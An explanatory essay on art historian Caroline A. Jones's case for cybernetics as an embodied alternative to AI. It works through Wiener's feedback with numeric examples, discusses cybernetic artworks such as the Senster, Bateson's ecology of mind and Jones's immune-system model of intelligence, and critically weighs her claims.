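# Caroline A. Jones on cybernetics as an alternative to disembodied AI

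## What is cybernetics, and how does it differ from AI?

Caroline A. Jones is an art historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who argues that artificial intelligence lost something important when it displaced cybernetics, an older science of machines and living things. She studies modern and contemporary art, focusing on its technologies and its relationship with science, according to her MIT profile page, *Caroline A. Jones*. Her MIT course "Automata, Automatism, Systems, Cybernetics" begins with the scientists Norbert Wiener, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, then moves to artists, feminists and postmodern theorists. Her own project "Latent Archive" is a machine-learning method for turning cinema into space, according to *The Algorithmic State* (2023), MA Curatorial Practice's announcement of one of her talks.

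Jones set out her argument in an essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of 25 essays on AI edited by the literary agent John Brockman. Brockman had known the New York artists who were reading Wiener in the 1960s. In his introduction, he traces the project to a meeting in Connecticut in September 2016, where the mood around AI reminded him of how Wiener's ideas had once spread through the culture. He wanted contributors to look at AI again in light of Wiener's warnings, but let them decide whether to mention Wiener. Kirkus Reviews noted that most did. Jones went further and treated cybernetics as an approach that AI had abandoned.

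### Feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, named the field in a 1948 book, after the Greek word for steersman. The name suits the field, since he considered ships' steering engines one of the earliest and best forms of feedback mechanism (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88*).

Feedback is the use of information about an action's result to adjust the next action. In the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1961) described it as a comparison in which the difference between the desired motion and the machine's actual motion becomes a new input.

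Suppose a thermostat controls a unit that can both heat and cool a room. The room is at 15 degrees and the target is 20. At regular intervals, the thermostat calculates the error (the target minus the actual temperature), and the unit changes the temperature by some multiple of that error. The table compares a unit that uses a small multiple with one that uses too large a multiple.

| Check | Unit corrects half the error | Unit corrects 2.5 times the error |
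|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 19.375 | 36.875 |

The cautious unit creeps up on 20. The other one overshoots by 7.5 degrees, then undershoots by 11.25, and each swing is half as large again as the last. If *k* stands for the multiple, the rule is

new temperature = old temperature + *k* × (20 − old temperature)

and each check multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.5 the error halves. With *k* = 2.5 it grows by a factor of 1.5 and changes sign, which is why the room is too hot at one check and too cold at the next. The room settles only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. So the same mechanism, with the same target and the same good information, either steadies the room or wrecks it, depending on how strongly it reacts.

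Delay makes the trouble worse, and the example includes a delay because the unit does nothing between checks. Wiener described the same failure in ships. When a correction comes too late and too strongly, the rudder overshoots, the next correction sends it too far the other way, and the steering starts to oscillate wildly, which engineers call hunting.

Wiener also found feedback in people. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. The gunner was often part of the control system, so the designers had to know how he behaved. Wiener and Bigelow came to suspect that voluntary movement depended on feedback. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system must keep receiving information about how far the hand still has to go. If so, there should be an illness in which this information arrives but the response to it is out of proportion.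 They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether he knew of one, and he immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. Wiener describes a patient who reaches for a cigarette, swings his hand past it, swings back too far, and ends in a useless and violent oscillation. He compares this to the way a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing back and forth.

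A second patient has the opposite trouble. Syphilis has damaged his spinal cord, so he can no longer sense the position of his legs and feet. His muscles are sound, but he has to watch his legs as he walks, and if someone blindfolds him, he falls over.

Wiener took the tremor as significant confirmation of his hypothesis. The evidence was modest, a known illness that fitted a prediction, and he and Rosenblueth regarded the paper they wrote with Bigelow in 1943 as a programme for future experiments. Wiener nonetheless drew a broad conclusion from the tremor. He wrote that some of the most characteristic activities of the nervous system make sense only as circular processes, which run out through the muscles and come back in through the senses. A theory of the brain alone would leave out the part of the process that runs through the rest of the body. Jones's case depends on this part of Wiener's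 work more than on any other.

### Coupled systems and the observer

In the thermostat example the target never moves. Many systems have no such fixed point. A coupled system consists of two or more systems each of whose behaviour continually changes the other's. An artwork that Jones discusses in an earlier talk, *A Common Sense* (2018), makes a convenient case. In the 1960s the German artist Hans Haacke sealed about an inch of water in a clear plastic cube, where it evaporates, condenses on the walls and runs down again. Jones points out that a visitor who stands close will alter this small weather system, because body heat crosses the plastic. Let *x* be the temperature inside the cube and *y* the temperature of the visitor's skin, and, with invented figures, let

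change in *x* = 0.25 × (*y* − *x*)

change in *y* = 0.05 × (*x* − *y*)

If the cube starts at 20 degrees and the skin at 32, one step brings them to 23 and 31.4, and the next to 25.1 and 30.98. Each line contains both letters, so nobody can work out the future of the cube without the visitor, or of the visitor's skin without the cube. (A living body would also make up the lost heat. Keeping temperature and other vital quantities within limits in this way is called homeostasis.)

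In Jones's account, Haacke thought of the cube as a system that ran without people, and he did not yet count the viewer as part of it. He had to drill a tiny hole in the top to let humidity and temperature even out with the room. For Jones, the hole illustrates a general problem with systems theory: somebody decides where a system's boundary lies, and theorists rarely discuss that decision.

Second-order cybernetics takes up that problem by counting the observer or designer as part of the system under study. Its best-known advocate was Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese-born cybernetician. According to Scott (2021), in *Second-order cybernetics*, von Foerster distinguished in 1974 between first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems. He argued that because it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, a complete theory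 would have to explain how its own author came to write it. In a lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he held that cyberneticians must likewise account for their own activity.

Second-order cybernetics makes two claims about observers. The first is causal, that observers may disturb what they observe, as the warm visitor disturbs the cube. The second is that a description of a system has to include its observer, even one who disturbs nothing. A first-order account of the thermostat starts from the target of 20 degrees, while a second-order account also includes the person who chose 20 and decided that temperature was the thing to control. The description covers more, but it adds no new mechanism or equation. Von Foerster's reason for widening it was partly moral, because he thought that people who claim to look on from outside find it easy to disown responsibility for what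 they say and do.

Gordon Pask and Gregory Bateson also matter to Jones. Pask, whom she calls a second-order cybernetician, built a set of "male" and "female" machines that signalled to one another in a London gallery in 1968. Bateson, an anthropologist, treated an organism and its environment as a single circuit, and Jones takes her idea of mind largely from him. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering (2010) places both men in a lively, experimental strain of cybernetics, in contrast to the field's reputation as a grim military and industrial science. Jones makes a similar distinction between "left" and "right" cybernetics.

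### The Dartmouth proposal and symbolic AI

The term "artificial intelligence" came from people who knew cybernetics and wanted an alternative. Brockman reports that the computer scientist John McCarthy disliked Wiener and refused to use the word "cybernetics". In August 1955 McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for support for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955, reprinted 2006) rests on the conjecture that learning and all other features of intelligence can, at least in principle, be described exactly enough for a machine to simulate them.

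If the conjecture is true, anyone with the right description of intelligence can run it on any sufficiently powerful machine. The proposers thought the main obstacle was their inability to write the programs, not a shortage of computing power. They listed seven aspects of the problem, including language, self-improvement and creativity. None is about having a body or acting on the world, although one mentions forming abstractions from sensory data. McCarthy had also worked on how a model of the brain relates to its environment, according to his biographical note.

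The entry on language contains an early form of what people later called symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and that generalizing means admitting a new word along with rules that tie it to other words. A small program can do this. Suppose it stores two facts, "Ada is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Cleo". We then add the word *grandparent*, with a rule that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The program matches the facts to the rule and concludes that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo. It would work equally well if the names were random strings of letters, and it needs no experience of families. Expert systems, which became popular in the late 1970s and early 1980s, applied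 this method to the rules that human specialists follow. In his essay for *Possible Minds*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram says that they "petered out".

The contrast with cybernetics is easy to exaggerate. Wiener, too, thought that a system's material mattered little for some purposes. He treated electrical, mechanical and nervous signals alike as messages, and applied one theory of feedback to both a rudder and an arm. But his theory requires a circuit, a path by which an action's effects return to whatever is acting. The grandparent program has no such path, so if it is wrong about Ada, nothing will correct it.

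### Neural networks

Most of today's AI works differently. An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A feedback process called training sets the weights, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input, and should turn an input of 2 into 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 4. A training rule might raise the weight by a tenth of the error times the input, here 0.8. The output rises to 3.6, and after another round to 4.56. If the rule used six-tenths instead, the first round would push the output to 11.6 and the errors would grow with every round, as in the overheated room, with the weight in place of the heater.

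Real networks do this with enormous numbers of weights. Wolfram says his company trained an image-recognition system on 30 million pictures until it could name about ten thousand kinds of things. He says its artificial neurons work in ways that have little to do with the brain's.

Neural networks have roots in both cybernetics and AI. The Dartmouth proposal listed "Neuron Nets" among its topics. Wiener held that the notion of learning machines was as old as cybernetics, and he gave the example of a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each possible move by weighing considerations such as the number of pieces and their mobility. Wiener counted it as a learning machine only when it revised these weightings based on games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

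Jones's essay criticizes any "intelligence" that people imagine as "untethered by either hardware or flesh", whether a programmer wrote it or a machine learned it. The essay never uses the term "symbolic AI", and its criticism also covers neural networks, the branch of AI that runs on feedback. Among the errors it lists are treating data as intelligence and calling digital networks "neural". There is a reasonable case for including learned systems, because the feedback in training fits a network to a collection of examples, and its weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a related point in *Questioning the Cranial Paradigm* (2019), a discussion Jones led for the website Edge. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, absorbs the statistical structure of something like the images on the web, which Gopnik called "a primitive way of relating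 to the external world."

Jones would not always accept feedback from the world as enough for intelligence either. In the 2018 talk she rejected the idea of intelligence as "something in a box driving a car", yet a self-driving car senses the road, steers, and senses the result, which makes it as clear a case of Wiener's circuit as any ship. She said then that intelligence depends utterly on people's engagement with one another. A year later, in the Edge discussion, she used the word more broadly, to mean being embedded in an environment and responding to it flexibly. A good enough robot might be intelligent in this second sense but not in the first.

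## What does Jones think was lost when AI replaced cybernetics?

Jones thinks when AI replaced cybernetics, researchers lost interest in how machines, bodies and surroundings affect one another. In her *Possible Minds* essay, "The Artistic Use of Cybernetic Beings", she looks for that interest among artists who took up cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s. She hopes their work can point towards a safer and more ethical future.

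Jones's history starts in 1950, when Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book on cybernetics for general readers. Few artists had access to a computer, but they used switches, copper wire, microphones and light sensors to build objects that responded to people. According to Jones, they cared about "actions rather than calculation or cognition", and wanted machines that seemed to have drives, instincts and feelings. She puts the high point in 1968, when the Howard Wise gallery in New York showed sculptures by Wen-Ying Tsai, and the curator Jasia Reichardt opened the exhibition *Cybernetic Serendipity* at London's Institute of Contemporary Arts.

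In Jones's account, several paths were still open around 1970, but then "information" became capital and "intelligence" came to equal data harvesting. She seems to mean that companies learned to profit from records of what people do, and called the results intelligent. She supports this with a list of harms, such as lost driving jobs, automated marketing and impersonal health care. She also contrasts Google DeepMind's stated ambition to "solve intelligence" with the more modest conjecture in the Dartmouth proposal. Most of the essay is about the art, and she does not explain who closed the other paths, or how.

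Jones also overgeneralizes when she writes that the artists of the late 1960s had no interest in intelligence and little in data. One of the three sections of *Cybernetic Serendipity* consisted of computer-made graphics, films, music and poems, and Reichardt described information as the main substance of the show, according to DFK Paris' *Exhibitionary Feedback. On Cybernetic Serendipity*. In a 2024 talk, ANU School of Cybernetics' *Once Upon a Time*, she recalled that the computer had allowed people who never considered themselves artists to make art. Intelligence did interest the critic Jack Burnham, who wrote *The Aesthetics of Intelligent Systems* and expected technology to end the one-way communication of traditional art. Jones herself mentions that Haacke had turned to data by 1972. The works she picks out fit her description better, although the maker of her best example, the Senster,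 did not share her view of it.

### The Senster

Edward Ihnatowicz, a Polish-born sculptor working in London, built the Senster for the electronics company Philips, which exhibited it in Eindhoven from 1970 to 1974. It was a steel arm about 15 feet long, with a head at the end and joints like those of a lobster's claw. Bown, Gemeinboeck and Saunders, in *The Machine as Autonomous Performer*, describe four microphones on the head, in two pairs, and two radar units that detected movement. A computer read these sensors and drove the hydraulic joints. (Jones calls it a twelve-bit machine, but Digital Canon's *The Senster* and evoluon.dse.nl's *The Senster* both give sixteen.)

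Each pair of microphones located a sound by comparing the signals that reached them. Sound from one side reaches the nearer microphone first, and the delay is

delay = distance between microphones × sin(angle) ÷ speed of sound

where the angle measures how far the source lies from straight ahead. Suppose the microphones are 34 centimetres apart and sound travels at 340 metres a second. A voice 30 degrees to the right then reaches the right-hand microphone half a millisecond early. If the head turns 30 degrees to the right, the delay falls to zero. The microphones moved with the head, so every turn changed what they picked up next. This is Wiener's circuit again, with the delay as the error.

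The program added a few rules about loudness and movement.

| What the sensors picked up | What the Senster did |
|---|---|
| A soft sound | Turned its head towards it |
| A soft sound that kept coming from one direction | Brought the rest of the arm closer, in stages |
| A loud noise or a sudden movement | Drew back |
| Too much noise all round | Rose up and ignored sounds until the noise died down |

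Digital Canon differs on one point and has the robot following fast movements. Ihnatowicz himself wrote that it moved away from violent gestures.

Jones is most interested in how these rules affected visitors. The machine came close only to people who spoke softly and moved gently, so visitors became part of a second feedback loop in which they spoke, saw the head pull away, and tried again more quietly. Ihnatowicz had this experience himself when he first connected the program to the machine, cleared his throat, and saw the head turn towards him. For Jones, works like this trained the public "to experience itself as embedded in a technologized environment".

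Reports of the actual public are less serene. In his 1975 essay *Towards a Thinking Machine*, Ihnatowicz compared the atmosphere to a zoo and complained of the constant din made by younger visitors. People waved, shouted and threw things, according to Digital Canon. The first version of the program responded to loud sounds, and school groups set off a cacophony because each response encouraged more shouting. At Philips's request, Ihnatowicz rewrote the program to favour gentler sounds. Visitors therefore changed the machine before it could calm them, but only through Ihnatowicz, who stayed for three months after the opening to watch people and reprogram it. The program itself learned nothing. A first-order account of the Senster would cover the sensors, the joints and perhaps the crowd, but would leave out Ihnatowicz, who adapted more than any other part of the system.

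Some evidence suggests that the responses mattered more than the machine's looks. During testing, Ihnatowicz ran the Senster through random movements, and children who saw it were very frightened. In the museum, where the same body responded to sound and movement, nobody was frightened, according to an account that Bown and colleagues quote. This is an anecdote, but it is close to a controlled comparison. Art and Electronic Media's *The Senster* attributes part of the effect to the hall's complicated acoustics and the unpredictable crowd, which made simple rules look sophisticated.

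Jones presents the Senster as a machine whose maker, Ihnatowicz, chose feeling over intelligence. But Ihnatowicz himself said that there wasn't "an iota of intelligence in it", that he "felt like a fraud" when people called it intelligent, and that any future monster of his would be more genuinely intelligent. He then took up AI research. In his 1975 essay, he argued that physical movement may be a precondition of perception. Nobody can tell how stiff a spring is without moving it, he reasoned, and a machine that could sense the force of its own movements might form a notion of weight by comparing that force with the force needed to shift an obstacle.

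So Ihnatowicz wanted an artificial intelligence with a body. Olszewska and Długosz (2019), in *Autonomia kodu w sztuce mediów*, point out that people at the time regarded robotics as the field that brought AI's main problems together, and that AI researchers in university laboratories were already building robot arms with cameras. This undermines Jones's contrast between artists who wanted behaviour and researchers who wanted intelligence. Ihnatowicz is also a better example of an open path than any she mentions, because he was a cybernetic sculptor with a definite proposal for how to do AI differently.

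### Steel rods, mobiles and dolls

In Tsai's sculptures, a vibrating plate shakes thin steel rods 30 times a second in a dark room with strobe lights. If the lights also flash 30 times a second, each flash catches the rods in the same position, and they seem to stand still. At 29 flashes a second, each flash catches them slightly later in their cycle, and they seem to sway once a second. Sound and proximity sensors control the flashing. When a visitor claps, the rods appear to dance, though they are shaking as before. The dance depends on the visitor's eyes as well as the steel, so it suits Jones's argument.

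Pask's five "male" and "female" machines hung from the ceiling at the London exhibition as *Colloquy of Mobiles*. In Pask's description, quoted by DFK Paris, a "male" had two drives, O and P, named after orange and puce light, which built up over time. It signalled with an intermittent light, and a cooperating "female" answered with a sound in the same rhythm, which could satisfy the drive. Unlike the Senster, the mobiles learned from these encounters. Visitors could join in with their own signals or disrupt an encounter, although Jones doubts that anyone could work out the program without reading the catalogue.

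Jones dislikes the sexual politics of all this, and calls Pask's piece "reactionary gender theater". In her short French text *Senster*, she adds that the theatre designer Yolanda Sonnabend, not Pask, designed the seductive fibreglass females. In her essay, she describes the cybernetic environments of the 1960s as uncritical and largely masculine, and says that women artists of the 1990s supplied the missing criticism. Lynn Hershman Leeson's *Dollie Clone Series* (1995–98) includes two interactive dolls, CyberRoberta and Tillie, the Telerobotic Doll, which make viewers aware that they are both voyeurs and on display. Jones credits feminist artists of the period with asking whose intelligence AI was trying to simulate.

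Judith Barry's *Imagination, Dead Imagine* (1991) projects an enormous androgynous head onto a cube of ten-foot screens, while fluids, powders and insects run down its face. Jones reads it as a refusal to count disembodied intelligence as intelligence. The work has no moving parts, and she describes no way for a visitor to affect it, so she evidently thinks that more than feedback was lost when AI replaced cybernetics. The tradition she describes as lost also includes suspicion about who builds a machine and whose mind or body serves as the model.

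### Left and right cybernetics

Jones's essay divides cybernetics into a right and a left. Right cybernetics, she writes, leads to automated weapons, Uber's hostility to human workers and the "capitalist dreams of Google". Left cybernetics is the work of theoretical biologists and anthropologists, above all Bateson, who tried to understand intelligent systems across species. In comments that Brockman printed with the essay, Jones admits that "left" is an inadequate term, partly a pun on what people left behind and partly a nod to California, the "Left Coast". She adds that the group she has in mind was beholden to the military-industrial complex, "sometimes very unhappily", and gave others the tools to criticize it.

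Jones both criticizes Wiener and relies on him. He named the field after a steersman, and Jones points out that while the steersman read the waves and the wind, slaves churned the oars "mindlessly (mechanically)". In a diagram of the ship as a feedback system, the rowers would be the engine. They supply the force but have no say in the ship's course, which the steersman corrects using feedback. Jones adds that "governor" comes from the same root as "cybernetics", and treats it as another word for masculine control. Yet she also asks whether automation has brought the "whips" that Wiener feared people would learn to love, and she calls it a "Wiener-like point" that a model of life is not life.

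Wiener hoped that machines would take over work that used people inhumanly. In *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, Hui (2024) finds that hope more than relevant today, but also observes that cybernetics could serve socialist, communist or neoliberal management equally well. If he is right, what makes cybernetics left-wing or right-wing must be what people want to control and who gets to decide, rather than the theory of feedback.

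### Gunners, messages and bodies

Historians have described a cybernetics that looks much less like an alternative to AI. Peter Galison did so in "The Ontology of the Enemy" in 1994, and N. Katherine Hayles did so in *How We Became Posthuman* in 1999, twenty years before Jones's essay.

Galison traces Wiener's outlook to his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, an argument Hayles summarizes in "Detoxifying Cybernetics", her chapter in Hui's collection. Wiener distinguished nature, an opponent that may resist a scientist's inquiry but does not cheat, from an enemy pilot, who will use any trick to win. He reasoned that people under stress repeat themselves, so even a pilot trying to deceive the gunner should be partly predictable. He simulated the chase with two lights on a wall, one for the dodging aircraft and one for the gunner. On real data, his predictor worked well for several runs by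 one pilot but failed when the pilot changed.

His design treated the gunner, the calculator and the gun as a single system held together by feedback. Jones admires much the same arrangement in the galleries, where a body and a machine continually adjust to each other. But his system was built to shoot down aircraft, so including a body in a feedback loop does not make it humane. Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan's book *Code* sets out to correct the story that cybernetics began in wartime, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?*, but the gunner was part of this system regardless of where the field began.

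Hayles's 1999 book is more awkward for Jones, who blames AI for separating information from bodies. Hayles argues that cybernetics itself helped to separate them. The mathematics of information shows how this could happen, because it measures a message without regard to what the message is made of. A message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries three bits (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), whether it travels along a nerve or a telephone wire. The founders of cybernetics had already begun the separation that Jones blames on AI. Wiener concluded that information is neither energy nor matter, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of two histories of cybernetics. The review also describes a 1943 paper in which Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow noted that organisms contain large protein molecules and machines are mostly metal, then treated the two alike because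 they behave alike.

Pickering's work is the best historical support for Jones's argument. In *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics* (2008), Pickering contrasts AI's picture of the brain as an organ that represents the world and deliberates about it with the British cyberneticians' picture of an organ that acts and adapts. Grey Walter's robot tortoises found their way around without an internal map. Pask's Musicolour machine turned a musician's playing into a light show and kept changing how the lights responded, so the musician and the machine had to keep adapting to each other. Pickering distinguishes this British work from the cybernetics of Wiener and McCulloch, as DFK Paris explains.

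But cybernetics had troubling projects of its own. Walter drove his tortoises "mad" by giving them contradictory signals, and compared his cures to shock treatment and lobotomy. Pask and Stafford Beer spent years looking for an adaptive system, such as a pond, that could replace a factory's human managers, a project that is hard to classify as either left or right cybernetics. They failed because, as Pickering puts it, they could not get such systems "to care about our projects".

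Jones has a good reply to Galison and Hayles. She claims only that people neglected one strand of cybernetics, and her remarks about the slaves, the military funding and the sexism of the early art show that she doesn't consider the whole field innocent. She can class a gunsight or a theory of disembodied messages as right cybernetics, and her case survives if something valuable remains. Pickering's history suggests that something does. But the reply works only if Jones can identify left cybernetics by its ideas, such as Bateson's view of mind, and then accept their results, good or bad. If every bad result counts as right cybernetics by definition, no historical fact could count against left cybernetics.

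### Did AI replace cybernetics?

McCarthy's refusal to use the word "cybernetics" supports Jones's view that the change of name was also a change of direction. But the people in the two fields are harder to separate. Jones lists Claude Shannon, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts among the early cyberneticians, and a few pages later says that Shannon co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, without remarking on the overlap. McCulloch and Pitts designed an artificial neural network in 1943, and Wolfram says that his company's image-recognition system uses the technology they imagined.

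Lindquist (2026) argues in *Weird A.I.* that the people who built the early neural networks deliberately made room for intuition, emotion and nonrational thought. Lindquist told Zewe in *Q&A* (2026) that many of these builders were psychologists who wanted to see how brains make productive mistakes, and that they added randomness to otherwise predictable computers. A rival camp in AI disagreed with them. Jones could fairly answer that a network with random connections is still a model of a brain, with no body to feel anything. But her complaint would then be narrower, because she could no longer say that the artists cared about feeling while AI cared only about calculation.

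Cybernetics also had troubles that AI did not cause. Hayles notes that most university departments of cybernetics had disappeared by 1970. She suggests this was because the subject fitted badly into a system of separate disciplines, and because its militarism and "black box" psychology counted against it. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Ronald Kline adds that cybernetics suffered partly from its own success, because words like "feedback" passed into everyday speech, while its links with science fiction and the counterculture put some scholars off.

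The ecological side of the field, which Jones wants back, grew after 1970 among the heirs of left cybernetics. Hayles considers 1979 to 1981 the crucial years. James Lovelock published his Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their environment regulate the Earth together. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela published their theory of autopoiesis, which holds that an organism continually produces its own parts and that living is itself a kind of knowing. Von Foerster's *Observing Systems* followed. On the theory of autopoiesis, computers know nothing because they do not produce themselves, and Hayles observes that machines tended to fade from the discussion. Meanwhile, AI researchers were building machines with little thought for ecology.

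## Where does Jones locate intelligence, if not in the head?

Jones locates intelligence in circuits that run through brains, bodies and their surroundings. In the 2019 Edge discussion she called the opposing view the "cranial paradigm", the assumption that intelligence sits in the head, or in a computer that imitates one. She draws her alternative mostly from Bateson.

### The man and the axe

Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, describes a man felling a tree with an axe. The shape of the cut affects what the man sees, which affects his brain, then his muscles, then the path of the axe, and then the cut again. Bateson credits the thinking to the whole loop of tree, eyes, brain, muscles and axe, although the man will say "I cut down the tree". Information travels round the loop, and Bateson defines a bit of information as "a difference which makes a difference".

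If an engineer recorded every signal from the man's brain to his muscles and played the recording to a mechanical arm in front of another tree, the first stroke might land well. But this tree would have a different grain and a knot in a different place, and within a few strokes the arm would be hacking at the wrong spot. Even a complete recording would suit only the cuts in the first tree.

Bateson also asks whether a blind man's self begins at the handle of his stick, at the tip, or halfway up. He calls these nonsense questions because the stick is a pathway for information, and drawing a boundary across it would leave the man's walking unexplained. When the man sits down to lunch, the stick is no longer part of the system for anyone trying to explain his eating.

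The theory has practical uses, such as explaining why a drinker's vow to fight the bottle can fail. The drinker treats his self as something outside the system that can control it, but Bateson holds that no part of a feedback system can control the rest on its own. Success also undermines the vow, because once the drinker has proved that he can stay sober, the challenge is gone and he risks a drink.

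The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have objected to theories of this kind on the grounds that a tree can affect a man's thinking without being part of it. Bateson's partial answer is to draw the boundary of a mind according to what he wants to explain, so the tree belongs to the system that explains the chopping. That is a sensible rule for explanations, but it doesn't settle where thinking happens. He also requires very little of a mind. He calls an elementary feedback system "the simplest unit of mind", so by his standard a thermostat and its room have a small one.

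Bateson writes that a computer with a thermometer and a fan shows mental characteristics with regard to its own temperature, but that its main work, turning inputs into outputs, is only an arc of a larger circuit that "always includes a man and an environment". That is no longer always true, because an AI agent can now write a program, run it, read the error message and try again many times before anyone looks at the result. Bateson counts any unit that works by trial and error as a mental system, so by his test the agent and its files qualify.

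### The larger Mind

Small circuits sit inside bigger ones, and for Bateson each person's mind is a subsystem of a "larger Mind". This Mind exists in the whole of society and the planet's ecology, and he thinks it may be what some people mean by God. His purpose is partly moral, because he believes that people who claim all mind for themselves will see the rest of the world as mindless and therefore theirs to exploit. He admitted that he could explain this view but not yet think that way. When he cut down a tree, he still thought "Gregory Bateson" was cutting it down.

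Jones's essay repeats the passage on the larger Mind nearly word for word, with a footnote to Bateson. She adds consciousness, which she describes as "streaming in and out" of us, and she treats Bateson's God as a stand-in for our experience of interacting with the world. Her claim is stronger than Bateson's. His circuits include much that nobody feels, such as hormones and reflexes, so he needs to show only that information crosses the skin, which it obviously does. Jones would have to show that experience crosses it too, and feedback alone can't establish that.

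Even Bateson's version needs another step, because a network of self-correcting loops need not form a single mind. A forest, a fishing fleet and a stock market may all affect one another, but each corrects for different things.

### Fireflies and the Game of Life

Jones's main recent example is a 2014 installation by the French artist Philippe Parreno, which she calls the "firefly piece". Drawings of fireflies flicker on a large LED screen above a band of shifting pixels. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *With a Rhythmic Instinction to be Able to Travel Beyond Existing Forces*, the pixels follow an adaptation of the Game of Life, and the lit cells determine both the order of the drawings and the intensity of the sound. A sequence lasts from a few minutes to many hours. It ends in a "death", when one drawing freezes for several seconds, and then another sequence begins.

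The mathematician John Horton Conway invented the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970) introduced it to readers of *Scientific American*. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each live or dead, with eight neighbours. All the cells change at once. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. Whether a live cell survives also depends on how many live neighbours it has, but the pre-publication manuscript of Jones's essay gets one of these rules wrong.

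| Live neighbours | Live cell under Conway's rule | Live cell in the manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Dies | Dies |
| 2 | Survives | Survives |
| 3 | Survives | Dies |
| 4 or more | Dies | Dies |

In a two-by-two block, each cell touches the other three, so under Conway's rule all four survive. No empty cell beside the block touches more than two live ones, so no cells are born and the block never changes. Under the manuscript's rule, all four cells die on the first move. The glider is a five-cell pattern that Gardner considered one of Conway's most remarkable discoveries because it crawls diagonally across the board. Under the manuscript's rule, it would vanish by the third move.

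The slip would ruin the game, but it doesn't affect Jones's argument about what any such game can show. She objects to a 2012 film by Stephen Hawking whose narrator suggests that Conway's rules show how a mind might arise, and that the cells can reproduce "just as life does in the real world". Parreno sets a mathematical simulation beside drawings of insects. Nobody takes the drawings for fireflies, and there is no more reason to take the simulation's grid for life. Jones writes that models become parts of intelligence "only when their creaturely counterparts engage them in lively meaning making".

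Jones is right that a model of life doesn't have to be alive. The philosopher John Searle similarly observed in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But some simulations do produce what they simulate. A program that simulates a person adding 17 and 25 actually adds them and gets 42. Jones's argument requires that simulating intelligence, like simulating rain, doesn't produce the real thing, and Parreno's piece can't show that.

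The firefly piece is also an awkward example of a coupled system. The Art Institute of Chicago's *Philippe Parreno* calls the Game of Life a "zero-player game", because people set up the first pattern and then only watch. Visitors have less influence over the fireflies than over the Senster.

At Edge, Jones chose a better example, Parreno's 2018 exhibition in Berlin, where microbes in a tank helped to control the lights and window blinds. She said the gallery responded to visitors as an immune system responds to invaders. *Philippe Parreno*, by the organisers, Berliner Festspiele, was written before the show took its final form and instead describes the microbes as an "alien brain in a vat" and the exhibition's "living control center", which keeps the cranial paradigm but replaces neurons with bacteria.

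### The immune system

Jones took her main model of intelligence at Edge from the immune system. It learns and remembers, and its cells travel throughout the body. Some immunity lasts a lifetime, while some needs boosters. The immune response also depends on where a substance enters the body. Food that the body tolerates in the mouth could set off a violent asthmatic response if injected into the lungs. Jones had thought about this because chemotherapy had nearly destroyed her own immune system and she had to work out how to rebuild it.

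Some of her immunology is unreliable. She described the polio vaccine as surrounded by "a witch's brew of cholera and diseased bacteria", but polio vaccines contain no cholera, and the usual adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen an immune response) are aluminium salts. She said that she was not a scientist and that much of what she was discussing was folk medicine.

Wolfram asked what overall model of the immune system immunologists now use. In older theories, antibodies and the antibodies against them formed a balanced network. Jones said she couldn't answer. He also asked why antibody production doesn't run away, which is the thermostat problem again. She replied that researchers had neglected the part of the system that learns tolerance. Her reply suggests where the control on antibody production might be found, but it doesn't explain how that control works, which an engineer would need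 to know to copy the immune system.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod challenged Jones's remark that the system's goals "shift every day". He thought the goal was always to protect the host and only the methods changed. Jones called this reasonable, then asked why evolution had not eliminated cancer. But a system can fail at a goal without changing it, and Axelrod's description fits the facts Jones had given better than hers does.

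The novelist Ian McEwan raised diseases in which the body attacks itself, and pointed out that the system can make mistakes. Jones agreed. She suggested that patients might learn to tolerate a protein by eating it, and cited promising results in mice. (A large trial in the 1990s gave people with multiple sclerosis myelin, the nerve-coating material under attack, to swallow. It did no better than a placebo.)

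McEwan's point is also relevant to Jones's most ambitious claim, that intelligence doesn't need representation. Gopnik had said that one kind of intelligence is taking in the structure of the outside world, either by representing it accurately or by adapting to it. Jones complained about "representation fetishists". She said that immune cells don't need a map of the body and only need to know where to go.

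Jones may be right about the map. But after an infection the body keeps cells whose receptors fit that particular microbe, and they speed up the response if it returns. A representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and guides action, and these cells come close to meeting that definition. Treating immune states as representations also helps explain immune errors. When immune cells attack the body's own collagen as if it were foreign, they are making a mistake, and it is hard to see how they could if their states stood for nothing.

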